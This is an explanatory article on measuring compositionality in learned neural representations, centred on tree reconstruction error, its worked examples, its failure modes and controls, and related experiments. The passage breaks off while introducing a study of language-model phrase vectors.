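# Tree Reconstruction Error and Other Measures of Compositionality in Learned Representations

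## What does it mean for a representation to be compositional?

A system is compositional if it represents complex things by combining representations of simpler ones. English is largely compositional. Someone who knows the words "green" and "bicycle", and knows how English adjectives modify nouns, understands "green bicycle" on first hearing. Artificial neural networks use learned lists of numbers as representations, and the list for a green bicycle need not share anything with the list for a green apple. Researchers have developed several measures of how far these learned representations break down into reusable parts. One of them, tree reconstruction error (TRE), is the distance between a network's representations and the closest approximation that an explicitly compositional model can produce.

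### Neurons, activations and features

A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each one by an adjustable weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well.

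Neurons are usually arranged in layers. The activations of all the neurons in a layer, listed in order, form a vector, which is also a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. This vector is the network's representation of the current input at that layer. Some networks produce strings of symbols instead, and these are also called representations.

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes. In the simplest case, one neuron stands for one feature. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gives the example of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Each of its output neurons stood for one phonetic feature, so the vowel of "we" was a pattern with 1 for "front", 1 for "tensed", 0 for "back" and 0 for "nasal". Each output neuron helped represent many sounds, so the output code was distributed.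 The input used a local code, with a separate neuron for each letter at each of seven positions. In many networks a feature has no neuron of its own, and researchers look for it as a direction in the activation space. The further the activation vector lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

Researchers can look for such directions by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network, on the activation vectors of the first. The SAE rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that every entry will match a feature that a person can recognise. The method assumes that a representation is a sum of parts.

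### The principle and its mathematical form

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states that, in language, the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning. It also extends this principle to systems that are not languages. A no-left-turn sign has a red circle, a diagonal bar and a bent arrow. Each contributes much the same meaning to other signs, so one can sensibly ask whether road signs are compositional.

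The logician Richard Montague gave the principle its mathematical form in 1970. Suppose that a rule of syntax $F$ joins two expressions $e_1$ and $e_2$, and that $m$ assigns a meaning to every expression. Then $m$ is compositional if there is some function $G$ on meanings such that

$$m(F(e_1, e_2)) = G(m(e_1), m(e_2)).$$

Joining two words and then looking up the meaning of the phrase gives the same result as looking up the two meanings and combining them. Mathematicians call a map with this property a homomorphism. The logarithm is a familiar example because $\log(ab) = \log a + \log b$, so anyone who knows the logarithms of 2 and 3 can add them to get the logarithm of 6.

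Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, carried the condition over to neural networks. Write $f(x)$ for the network's representation of an input $x$, and $*$ for a composition function, the rule that turns two representations into one. The network is compositional if

$$f(x) = f(a) * f(b)$$

whenever $x$ consists of $a$ and $b$.

A simple example has four objects: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. The primitives, the parts that the analysis does not divide further, are "red", "blue", "circle" and "square". A derivation is a tree that shows how an object is built from primitives. Each tree here has two branches, as in ⟨red, circle⟩, but trees can also nest, so a scene with two objects would have the derivation ⟨⟨red, circle⟩, ⟨blue, square⟩⟩. The composition function in this example is addition. The table gives three invented networks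 that represent each object with two numbers.

| Object | Exact | Near | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (7, 1) |
| Red square | (3, 5) | (3, 5) | (2, 9) |
| Blue circle | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (4, 4) |
| Blue square | (1, 5) | (1, 6) | (0, 6) |

The "exact" network satisfies the equation. If red is (3, 0), blue (1, 0), circle (0, 2) and square (0, 5), each object's vector is the sum of its colour and shape vectors. We can check the equation without finding these primitives, because changing a circle into a square has to add the same vector whatever the colour. In the exact network it adds (0, 3) both times. In the "near" network it adds (0, 3) to the red circle and (0, 4) to the blue one. In the "arbitrary" network the two changes, (−5, 8) and (−4, 2), differ much more.

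The quick check is useful because the network may never have received "red" on its own as input. In Montague's setting, the meaning of each word can be looked up, but here $f(\text{red})$ may not exist. Andreas therefore treats the primitives' vectors as unknowns and searches for the ones that fit best, which is the starting point of TRE.

Addition also fails to record which colour goes with which shape when a scene contains two objects. In the exact network, the representations of a red circle and a blue square sum to (4, 7), and so do those of a red square and a blue circle. This is the binding problem, which Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) illustrate with a red apple and a green pear in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*.

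### Inputs, representations and behaviour

"This network is compositional" can be a claim about its inputs, its representations or its behaviour, and it's easy to take evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

The three networks in the table represent the same four objects with different codes, so we can't infer how a network stores colours and shapes from the fact that they combine freely in the data. Fodor and Pylyshyn make the same point about minds in a footnote to *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They say that the thought "P and Q" has the thought "P" as a part, but it doesn't follow that the mental state carrying the thought also has parts.

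Compositional generalisation, which is separate from having compositional representations, means behaving correctly on new combinations of familiar parts, such as handling the blue square after training on only the other three objects. Compositional codes should help with this. In the exact network, the first number gives the colour and the second gives the shape, so whatever the later layers have learned to do with those numbers will carry over to the blue square. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong et al., 2024) gives the example of a vision model that has seen cows and beaches only separately. It should still represent a cow on a beach properly if its codes for objects and backgrounds are compositional.

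But neither property guarantees the other. A network that gives all four objects the same vector satisfies the additive equation (with that vector for both colours and zero for both shapes), yet its vectors don't distinguish circles from squares. Andreas also trained pairs of networks to communicate and found that some generalised well even though their messages fitted a compositional model poorly.

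The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes three kinds of compositionality in human language, and the distinction is useful for networks too. In process compositionality, people actually carry out the computations of a compositional analysis. State compositionality is weaker and requires only that a compositional analysis fits, regardless of what people compute. In outcome compositionality, only the input–output behaviour looks compositional, as when someone uses "better late than never" correctly but has memorised it whole. For a network, a good fit of $f(x) = f(a) * f(b)$ is evidence of state compositionality, and a test on new combinations gives evidence about outcome compositionality. Process compositionality needs further evidence, since a network's vectors can happen to combine additively without any later layer using that structure.

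### Can vectors carry structure at all?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's footnote is part of a larger attack on connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind as a network of simple units that does not operate on symbols. They observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John", and they called this systematicity. Someone who learned a language from an enormous phrase book could know one sentence without the other, because each line would be a separate item. Speakers can understand both, they argued, because the two sentences consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. They held that thought is systematic in the same way, so thoughts must have parts too.

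A connectionist could reply that a set of active features, "John-as-agent", "loves" and "the-girl-as-patient", is enough to represent "John loves the girl". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that if these features are atoms, "John-as-agent" is no closer to "John-as-patient" than it is to "has a handle", so there's no reason why a system that can represent John as agent should also be able to represent him as patient. They concluded that the architecture of the mind is not a connectionist network, though a symbolic mind might run on one.

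Smolensky wrote that his 1990 paper began as a response to this attack. He treated the question as the mathematical problem of mapping structured objects, such as trees, to a vector space. His solution, a tensor product representation, multiplies a vector for each part by a vector for its role and adds the results, so it uses the same vector for John whether he is the lover or the loved. One can recover the parts exactly as long as the structure does not exceed the network's capacity.

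Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) continued the argument in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* by posing a dilemma. If connectionism can't account for systematicity, it is not an adequate basis for a theory of cognition. If it can, but only through processes that are sensitive to the parts of mental representations, it is at best an implementation of the classical, symbolic theory. Connectionists kept building models to meet the challenge, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was still generally unclear whether any of them had succeeded.

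Smolensky's construction shows that vectors can carry constituent structure, but it does not by itself explain why a mind made of vectors would have to be systematic, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the debate was about whether thoughts have meaningful constituents and whether each constituent contributes the same thing to every thought in which it occurs, which is not exactly the question of compositionality.

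The dispute does not settle the main question about trained networks, which is whether the vectors they learn have the structure that Smolensky showed to be possible. Smolensky designed his vectors, whereas a trained network learns its own. In 2020 Greff and colleagues took networks' repeated failures to generalise systematically as a sign that they do not learn compositional representations, but the later entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that large language models form at least partial compositional analyses, which they seem to learn just from imitating text.

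### Why a yes-or-no test fails

Trained networks almost never satisfy the homomorphism condition exactly. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to improve performance on a task, and performance usually doesn't depend on whether the blue square ends up at (1, 5) or at (1, 5.02). A yes-or-no test would put the table's "near" network in the same class as the "arbitrary" one. Andreas gives a similar example with an invented code for coloured shapes, in which "xx" mostly goes with blue and "aa" mostly with square. No assignment of strings to primitives reproduces every message, but this one reproduces them approximately, and it seems well worth knowing how closely. A strict test would also exclude human language. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that people consider language largely compositional even though the meanings of words depend on the other words in the sentence.

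The test is worthless if any composition function is allowed. Andreas shows that if every input has its own derivation, some composition function always fits perfectly, since the function can be a lookup table of the network's outputs. For the arbitrary network, defining red $*$ circle as (7, 1), red $*$ square as (2, 9) and so on makes the equation hold without error. Semanticists had run into the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1994 result by Zadrozny, which shows how to make any assignment of meanings compositional by replacing the old meanings with new ones from which the old can be recovered. So whoever measures compositionality has to choose a restricted kind of composition function beforehand, and the score is always relative to that choice.

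Any measure of this kind depends on three choices, one of which is the rule for combining the parts. The simplest rule is addition. A more flexible rule multiplies each part by a learned matrix before adding, which lets the order of the parts matter. A good fit is weaker evidence of compositionality when the rule is more flexible, because a flexible rule can fit more representations.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as a part, because the principle doesn't specify this. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that "sleeps" can count as one unit or as "sleep" plus the present tense. Colour and shape are natural parts for the four objects, but a network might have sorted them by some other property, and a test based on colour and shape would then miss that structure. Most of the measures require the researcher to supply the parts, while a few try to find them.

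The last choice is how to measure the prediction error, and it matters a good deal even in the toy example. Predicting the blue square by addition from the other three objects gives (1, 5) for the near network. The true vector is (1, 6), so the error is 1 in straight-line distance. For the arbitrary network, the prediction is (−1, 12) and the true vector is (0, 6), an error of about 6.1. Cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, gives errors of about 0.0005 and 0.0035. It runs from 0 to 2, so by this measure both networks look almost perfectly compositional, even though the arbitrary network's numbers follow no rule.

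## How does tree reconstruction error work, and when can it mislead?

Tree reconstruction error measures how close a trained network is to being compositional, rather than giving a yes-or-no answer. The researcher fits an explicitly compositional model to the network's outputs as closely as possible and reports the distance that remains. The procedure is simple, but the result is harder to interpret, because some networks with no interesting structure also score close to zero.

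### Fitting a compositional model

Andreas assumes that the researcher already knows how each input breaks down into parts. A function $D$, called the derivation oracle, maps each input $x$ to this breakdown, its derivation $D(x)$. The derivation might be the drawing program's settings for a computer-drawn shape, or a linguist's parse for a phrase.

The researcher then chooses a distance $\delta$ between representations and a composition function $*$. The definition requires $\delta$ to be zero only when two representations are identical. Cosine distance, which Andreas uses in two of the paper's experiments, does not strictly meet this requirement because it ignores differences in vector length.

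The compositional model $\hat f_\eta$ has one adjustable vector $\eta_i$ for each primitive $d_i$. Its output for a single primitive is that vector, and for anything larger it works up the tree:

$$\hat f_\eta(d_i) = \eta_i, \qquad \hat f_\eta(\langle d, d' \rangle) = \hat f_\eta(d) * \hat f_\eta(d').$$

Every tree that contains "red" uses the same $\eta_{\text{red}}$. Changing that vector to fit the red circle better also changes the prediction for the red square, so the model can't fit each object separately.

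Fitting the model means finding the primitive vectors with the smallest total distance to the network's representations:

$$\eta^* = \arg\min_\eta \sum_i \delta\big(f(x_i), \hat f_\eta(D(x_i))\big).$$

The distance left over for one input is its own score, and the mean over all $n$ inputs is the score of the dataset:

$$\mathrm{TRE}(x) = \delta\big(f(x), \hat f_{\eta^*}(D(x))\big), \qquad \mathrm{TRE}(\mathcal X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{TRE}(x_i).$$

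Lower scores mean a better compositional fit. The score for each input helps identify exceptions, such as two-word phrases that don't mean what their words suggest. The score for a whole dataset can be used to compare different networks, or one network at different stages of training.

A later variant in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) replaces the free vectors with the network's own representations of the parts and fits only the composition rule. This works for phrases because a language model can take each half of a phrase as a separate input.

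### Four objects, step by step

Suppose a network represents a red circle as (1, 1), a red square as (1, 0), a blue circle as (0, 1) and a blue square as (0, 0). The composition function is addition, and the distance is squared straight-line distance. Each of the four vectors is exactly the sum of a color vector and a shape vector if red is (1, 0), circle is (0, 1), and blue and square are both (0, 0).

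A computer can find such vectors by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges every adjustable number to lower the error. With addition and squared distance, the gradient for "red" is twice the sum of (prediction minus actual vector) over the red objects. If all four primitives start at zero, the prediction for both red objects is (0, 0), so the gradient is $-2 \times [(1, 1) + (1, 0)] = (-4, -2)$. A step of size 0.1 against the gradient moves red to (0.4, 0.2). The same step moves circle to (0.2, 0.4), so the prediction for the red circle is now (0.6, 0.6), more than halfway to (1, 1). Further steps reduce the total error to zero.

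The fitted primitive vectors are not unique. Adding (5, 5) to both colour vectors and subtracting it from both shape vectors leaves every prediction unchanged. The fit therefore determines the difference between the vectors for red and blue, but not the vectors themselves.

Now move the blue square to (0, 0.8). We can measure how far the four vectors are from being additive with the alternating sum

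$$f(\text{red circle}) - f(\text{red square}) - f(\text{blue circle}) + f(\text{blue square}) = (0, 0.8).$$

This sum is the interaction, the part of the joint representation that separate colour and shape contributions can't produce. For any additive model the same sum is zero, because each colour and each shape appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. So the errors on the four objects, with those signs, must add up to (0, 0.8). Squared distance penalises one large error more than several small ones, so the best fit spreads the interaction equally across the four objects.

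| Object | Network's vector | Best additive prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 1) | (1, 0.8) | 0.04 |
| Red square | (1, 0) | (1, 0.2) | 0.04 |
| Blue circle | (0, 1) | (0, 1.2) | 0.04 |
| Blue square | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0.6) | 0.04 |

The dataset and every object in it score 0.04, although only one object moved. Plain straight-line distance doesn't identify the moved object either. The four distances must add up to at least 0.8, so the minimum mean is 0.2, but many solutions reach it. One puts the whole 0.8 on the blue square, another puts it all on the red circle, and a third gives 0.2 to each object. The solution a program reports will depend on details such as its starting point.

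This is a limit of the data more than a defect of the measure. The same four vectors would result from starting with a different additive code, with the red circle at (1, 0.2), and moving the red circle instead, so we can't tell from them which object was moved. With more colours and shapes, the displaced object becomes easier to identify. In a grid of five colours and five shapes with one object displaced by 0.8, the least-squares fit leaves an error of about 0.51 on that object, 0.13 on the eight objects that share its colour or shape, and 0.03 on the other sixteen. Scores for single inputs are therefore informative only when each part occurs in many combinations.

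With addition and squared distance, the problem is ordinary linear regression, so standard algebra gives the best fit directly, without gradient descent. In *Do Audio Representations Compose Additively?*, Xue, Guo and colleagues (2026) write the problem as $SW \approx R$. Each row of $S$ stands for one combination of sounds and has a 1 for every sound that is present. Each row of $W$ is the fitted contribution of one sound, and $R$ contains the network's vectors.

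### Symbol strings and learned rules

Andreas also applied TRE to discrete representations, using messages that pairs of networks send each other. Each message has four characters from an alphabet of sixteen. Each character becomes a list of sixteen numbers, with a single 1 marking which character it is and 0s elsewhere, so a message has 64 numbers. The distance is the sum of absolute differences ($\ell_1$), so one completely wrong character adds 2 to it.

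Each message describes two objects, with a derivation such as ⟨⟨green, square⟩, ⟨blue, triangle⟩⟩. Because of the binding problem, addition can't tell this scene from one with a green triangle and a blue square, so Andreas uses a rule with two learned matrices:

$$\theta * \theta' = A\theta + B\theta'.$$

Applied twice, it gives the first scene the prediction

$$A^2\eta_{\text{green}} + AB\,\eta_{\text{square}} + BA\,\eta_{\text{blue}} + B^2\eta_{\text{triangle}}.$$

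In the other scene, square and triangle swap places, so $B^2$ multiplies square and $AB$ multiplies triangle. The two predictions now differ, as long as $AB$ and $B^2$ are different matrices. Andreas restricts $A$ and $B$ so that they can only move characters between positions in the message, not turn one character into another.

Gradient descent adjusts quantities by small amounts, and characters can't change that way. The network's messages therefore stay as they are, but the primitives' vectors can contain any numbers, so "green" could contribute a third of an "x" to the second position. The distance then changes smoothly almost everywhere as the vectors change. At the corners of the absolute value, where no single slope exists, the algorithm can use any slope between those on the two sides. The algorithm adjusts the matrices and the primitives together.

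Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, tested how much the choice of rule matters. They wrote nine codes by hand, most for 625 objects (25 colours times 25 shapes). One was plainly compositional, with a fixed letter for each colour and each shape. Six combined the parts in more complicated ways. The other two, a random code and a "holistic" one that gives each object its own arbitrary pair of letters, had no structure. They then fitted each code with addition, with unrestricted matrices $A$ and $B$, and with a small neural network with 50 hidden units.

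Addition and the matrix rule gave similar scores, as expected when every derivation is a pair ⟨colour, shape⟩. The vector for red is a free parameter, so addition can learn $A\eta_{\text{red}}$ directly, and the matrix rule can't fit anything that addition can't. The matrices add expressive power only when the same primitive can appear in different positions in the tree, as "green" can when either of two objects may be green.

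The extra flexibility of the neural-network rule made the measure less accurate. The rule achieved low error even on the random and holistic codes, which Korbak and colleagues attribute to overfitting, and it wrongly gave a poor score to one of the structured codes.

### What a score of zero means

Andreas proves two short results about TRE. The first, Remark 1, is that the error is zero for every input exactly when the homomorphism condition holds. If the network satisfies $f(x) = f(a) * f(b)$, then setting each primitive's vector to the network's own representation of that primitive makes every prediction correct. Conversely, if the error is zero for every input, then $f$ and $\hat f$ agree everywhere, and since $\hat f$ composes by definition, so does $f$.

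The proof assumes that the parts are also inputs. For the four coloured shapes, $f(\text{red})$ may not exist, so zero error means slightly less. It means that some assignment of vectors to colours and shapes reproduces the network's outputs, but not that the network computes those vectors.

If every input has its own derivation, some composition function always brings the error to zero (Remark 2), as the lookup table described earlier proves. The neural-network rule of Korbak and colleagues has the same problem in practice, since a rule with enough parameters can come close to memorising such a table. So the researcher has to fix beforehand a rule that can fit only a limited number of different codes, not just one that is simple to write down.

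Researchers don't always know which restriction is right. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) introduces a related score, Homomorphism Error. To compute it, the paper fits a linear rule, a bilinear rule (which also multiplies the two parts together) and a small neural network, then averages the three errors to avoid favouring one form of composition. This seems reasonable, but the average doesn't show which rule fitted, and it can fall just because the most flexible of the three has memorised more.

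The condition in Remark 2 that derivations are unique also matters. Two photographs of a red circle have the same derivation, so every compositional model makes the same prediction for both. If the network puts them at (1, 1.1) and (1, 0.9), no composition function can bring their average squared error below 0.01. The lowest possible TRE therefore depends on how tightly the network groups inputs with the same derivation, and a network can lower its score by tightening these groups without becoming more additive. Xue and colleagues avoid this for their audio clips by averaging all clips with the same labels before fitting.

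### Low error without structure

The most obvious degenerate case is a network that gives every input the same vector, which satisfies the additive equation and so has a TRE of zero. Many of the low-TRE codes in the message-sending networks Andreas trained came from trivial strategies of this kind, such as a speaker sending the same message for every input.

Partial collapse has a similar but milder effect. If a network shrinks all four vectors in the worked example to a tenth of their size, the squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.0004. The geometry is the same and the code is no more compositional, but anyone comparing the two networks' raw scores would think the shrunken code was more compositional.

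Cosine distance removes the effect of overall length, but it can be misleadingly small when vectors all point in roughly the same direction, as they do in many networks. If we add (10, 10) to each vector in the worked example, the additive fit can absorb the shift completely, so the straight-line errors stay at 0.2. But the cosine distance between the red circle and its prediction drops from about 0.006 to about 0.00004. The vectors now lie in a narrow cone, so the angle between almost any prediction and almost any target is small.

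In a real example, Xue and colleagues tested three trained audio networks on short recordings of sounds in the home. Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT had learned from speech, and CLAP had learned to match many kinds of sound with text. For combinations of sounds left out of the fit, the additive prediction had an average cosine similarity of 0.992 to HuBERT's actual vector. When they shuffled the labels, so that "speech" and "television" no longer referred to the right recordings, the best of 100 shuffles still reached 0.988.

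A further way to get a low error is to have too many adjustable vectors for the number of inputs. Take $n$ colours and $m$ shapes and give all $nm$ objects vectors at random. On average, the best additive fit leaves a fraction

$$\frac{(n-1)(m-1)}{nm-1}$$

of the variance (the mean squared distance of the vectors from their average) unexplained. For two colours and two shapes, this is one third. In other words, an additive model "explains" two thirds of the variance of pure noise. For 25 colours and 25 shapes it explains only about 8%. A score from a small grid therefore says very little by itself.

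### Controls

A researcher can easily catch a collapsed or shrunken code by dividing the squared error by the variance. In the worked example, the average of the four vectors is (0.5, 0.7) and the variance is 0.42, so the additive model leaves $0.04/0.42$, or about 10%, unexplained. Shrinking all the vectors to a tenth doesn't change this ratio. If a network gives every input the same vector, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the researcher can see that there was no variance to explain. The researcher should measure the variance around the average vector, not from the origin. Xue and colleagues divide by the overall length of the vectors instead, which gives HuBERT an error of only 0.134 on the home recordings, but the best shuffle is nearly as low at 0.159.

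Shuffling the labels is the more general control. It keeps the representations and the number of parts but breaks the connection between them, so it shows what error the fitting procedure would produce without that connection. The four objects in the worked example can be labelled in 24 ways, and eight of these give an error of 0.04, eight give 0.09 and eight give 0.29. The true labelling gives 0.04, but so does a third of all shuffles, so a shuffle test on four objects cannot give strong evidence of compositionality, however additive the representations are.

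Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019), in *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning*, built a control of this sort into the score. They compared networks for recognising birds, animals and scenes. Some were variational autoencoders, which learn codes that stay close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. Sylvain and colleagues considered such codes inherently easier to decompose, whatever the labels, so their "TRE ratio" divides the TRE for real attributes, such as wing colour, by the TRE for randomly assigned ones. If the ratio is close to 1, the real attributes fit no better than random ones.

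A statistically reliable gap between real and shuffled labels may still be tiny, as with HuBERT's 0.992 against 0.988. Such a gap also doesn't mean that the parts *add*, because real labels will do better than shuffled ones if recordings with similar labels have similar vectors for any reason.

Leaving some combinations out of the fit makes the test stricter. In the worked example, a fit to the other three objects places the blue square at (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (1, 1) = (0, 0), which is 0.8 from its true position. This error is the full size of the interaction, whereas the error was only 0.2 when the fit included the blue square. Every part must still occur in the remaining data, or the model will have no vector for it.

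Xue and colleagues held out about a fifth of the 1,289 sound combinations in FSD50K, a large collection of labelled recordings, across 20 random splits. They added a baseline that doesn't compose anything. It either copies the vector of the training combination with the most similar labels or averages the training vectors, weighted by label overlap. The table gives the mean results. Relative error is the size of the errors divided by the size of the vectors.

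| Network and measure | Additive fit | Shuffled labels | Label overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP, cosine similarity | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| CLAP, relative error | 0.78 | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| HuBERT, cosine similarity | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| HuBERT, relative error | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

CLAP looks more compositional than HuBERT when each is compared with the controls, although HuBERT's raw numbers are far better. CLAP's additive fit beats both baselines, which are shuffled labels and copying a neighbour with overlapping labels, but its lead over the second is modest and its error is still large. HuBERT's fit is no better than shuffled labels in cosine similarity and clearly worse than copying a neighbour.

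HuBERT's result may partly reflect the fitting method, because Xue and colleagues didn't subtract the average vector before fitting on FSD50K. If all of a network's vectors share a large component, the vectors fitted to individual sounds have to supply it, so a recording with six labels will get too much of it and a recording with one label too little. The problem doesn't arise for coloured shapes, which always have one colour and one shape. For inputs with varying numbers of parts, it would be worth running the fit with the average subtracted before drawing conclusions about the network.

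None of these controls shows whether the structure came from the network or was already in its inputs. Sound waves from different sources add up in the air, so a network that passed on the waveform unchanged would do very well on an additive test. Images of separate objects on a black background behave similarly. *COAT* (Xie, Morcos and colleagues, 2022) introduces a measure for scenes with several objects that is designed to count only structure beyond what the raw pixels contain. TRE can be adapted in the same spirit by also computing the score on the inputs and checking whether the network's score is any better.

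### Compositionality and compression during training

These problems affect the interpretation of Andreas's first experiment with TRE, which concerned the information bottleneck theory of deep learning. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that a network first learns to reduce its errors and then compresses its representations by discarding details of the input that the task doesn't need. The theory describes compression as a fall in mutual information, the number of bits that a representation carries about its input. Andreas hypothesized that compression finds compositional representations, because the network would keep the attributes that matter for its decision and discard the rest.

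The task used Color MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits in various colours. The network received two images that shared some visual concept, such as "digit 8 on a black background" or "green with heavy stroke", and had to decide whether a third image was an example of the same concept. A small image network turned each picture into a vector $z$. The model then computed

$$\theta = \tanh(W(z_1 + z_2))$$

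from the two examples, where $W$ is a learned matrix and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Its answer depended on how well $\theta$ matched the vector of the third image. Andreas treated $\theta$ as the network's representation of the concept and the attributes (background colour, digit colour, digit and stroke) as primitives. The rule was addition and the distance was cosine distance. The networks trained on 9,000 image triplets and reached 75.2% accuracy on average over ten runs. They couldn't have reached 100%, since two examples often fit more than one concept.

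On the 500 validation examples, TRE and the estimated mutual information both started low, then rose and fell together, falling after the mutual information peaked. Their correlation over the ten runs was $r = 0.70$. Andreas concluded that the results were consistent with the hypothesis.

The low scores at the beginning are an instance of collapse. Andreas explains that an untrained network's representations encode little about the differences between inputs, so the additive model has hardly anything to get wrong. Taken at face value, the scores would rank the untrained network among the most compositional in the experiment. The correlation doesn't depend on this stretch, however. Andreas also computed it from the peak of the mutual information onward and found $r = 0.71$. The p-values are tiny (below $10^{-10}$ for the full runs), but they were presumably calculated as if every checkpoint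 were an independent observation, even though successive epochs of one run resemble each other and there were only ten runs.

A bigger difficulty is that the mutual information estimate may not have measured mutual information. Andreas followed earlier work and estimated it by binning, which divides each neuron's range into intervals and treats vectors as identical if they fall into the same intervals. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that in a network without random noise, with activation functions like tanh, the true mutual information is either infinite or constant throughout training. If 500 images each have a different vector, the vector always identifies the image, so it carries $\log_2 500$, about 9 bits, no matter how training moves the vectors. The binned estimate falls below this only when several vectors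 share the same bins. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier experiments had been tracking clustering, in which the vectors for inputs from the same class move closer together.

Clustering could produce Andreas's correlation without any change in how attributes combine. Many pairs of images illustrate the same concept, so TRE has the kind of floor described above, which depends on the scatter within each concept. Suppose the vectors for each concept move closer to their average, which stays fixed. More vectors then share bins, so the mutual information estimate falls. Predictions for individual examples also improve, so TRE falls too.

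The low mutual information at the start of training may also have a mundane cause. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, point out that small random starting weights produce small activations, which occupy only a few bins. This does not happen in their networks, whose neurons output only 0 or 1, and the estimates they plot are highest at the first epoch. They also found that with 1,000 samples, estimates were too low for about seven or more such neurons and eventually levelled off at the logarithm of the number of samples. By comparison, Andreas had 500 examples and vectors of 64 numbers.

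Compression can still be real. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, used networks that compute with a limited set of discrete values, so they could calculate the mutual information exactly. They saw compression in the output layer every time and concluded that the original findings were not artefacts of binning. In the hidden layers, compression depended on the activation function. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) likewise reports that the compression phase disappeared when researchers in 2018 replaced tanh with ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. Andreas's $\theta$ is the output of a tanh, so the result might not carry over to networks without one.

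Recent work has also weakened the case for inferring other properties from compression. Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks and often saw compression late in training, but it wasn't consistently associated with better performance on new data. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, found that low mutual information doesn't reliably go with tight clusters, even in networks where mutual information is well defined. So treating Andreas's estimate as a measure of clustering doesn't justify drawing conclusions from it about information in general.

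The experiment supports the claim that, in this small network, an additive model fitted individual representations better as the binned estimate fell. To test whether the attributes also combined more additively, one could fit a second model that gives each concept its own free vector and so needs no composition. This model's error would measure the scatter within concepts, and only the gap between its error and the additive model's would be due to interaction between attributes. If that gap also shrank relative to the variance between concepts, the case for Andreas's hypothesis would be much stronger.

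## Are a language model's phrase vectors built from the vectors of their parts?

People can judge how closely a phrase's meaning follows from its words, which provides an outside standard for checking TRE that Andreas's coloured digits lacked. A graduate student is a student, for example, but a gravy train is neither a train nor made of gravy. If TRE tracks compositionality in this sense, it should be higher for "gravy train" than for "graduate student".

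### Noun compounds

Andreas tested this on two-word noun compounds that people had rated from 0 (not compositional) to 5. The vectors came from FastText, a program that learns one fixed vector per word by predicting words from their neighbours. Before training, Andreas joined each compound into a single item, so "gravy train" had its own vector, learned separately from those of "gravy" and "train". The training text was 250 million words from newspapers, and each vector had 100 numbers. The composition function was addition and the distance was cosine distance.

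The rank correlation between TRE and the human ratings was −0.34, so compounds with larger errors tended to have lower ratings, as expected. "Application form", "polo shirt" and "research project" had the lowest errors, while "fine line", "lip service" and "nest egg" had the highest. The square of −0.34 is about 0.12, so TRE accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in people's rankings.

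Even this may be partly due to word frequency. In *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, Liu and Neubig point out that people give higher ratings to more frequent compounds in this dataset and a similar one. A model also learns a frequent compound's vector from more examples, which could lower the compound's TRE regardless of its meaning.

### Fitted parts and the model's own parts

Andreas asks a different question from Liu and Neubig. The vector that Andreas fits for "gravy" may differ from FastText's vector for the word, while Liu and Neubig use the variant of TRE that takes the parts' vectors from the model.

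Fitting the part vectors and using the network's own can give opposite results. Suppose a network gives "red circle", "red square", "blue circle" and "blue square" four different vectors, each the sum of a color vector and a shape vector, but gives "red" and "blue" the same vector when each occurs alone. TRE is zero because fitted parts reproduce the four phrase vectors exactly. But no rule can produce all four from the network's own word vectors, because "red circle" and "blue circle" have the same inputs.

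Fitted parts can also hide an idiom. If "nest" occurs only in "nest egg", the fit can set "nest" to the vector for "nest egg" minus the vector for "egg", and the error disappears. Other data can prevent this by constraining "nest", either through more phrases containing it or through the word as an input on its own (Andreas defines derivations for single words). Using the model's own vectors for the parts avoids this problem, but a word may not have the same representation on its own as it does inside a phrase.

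### Predicting 823,000 phrases

Liu and Neubig collected 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with hand-annotated grammatical structure. They split each phrase in two according to its syntax tree, so "in the marketplace" became "in" and "the marketplace". They ran the phrase and both parts separately through four language models, BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, which were released between 2018 and 2021 and are small by current standards. All four are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector for each token that depends on the tokens around it.

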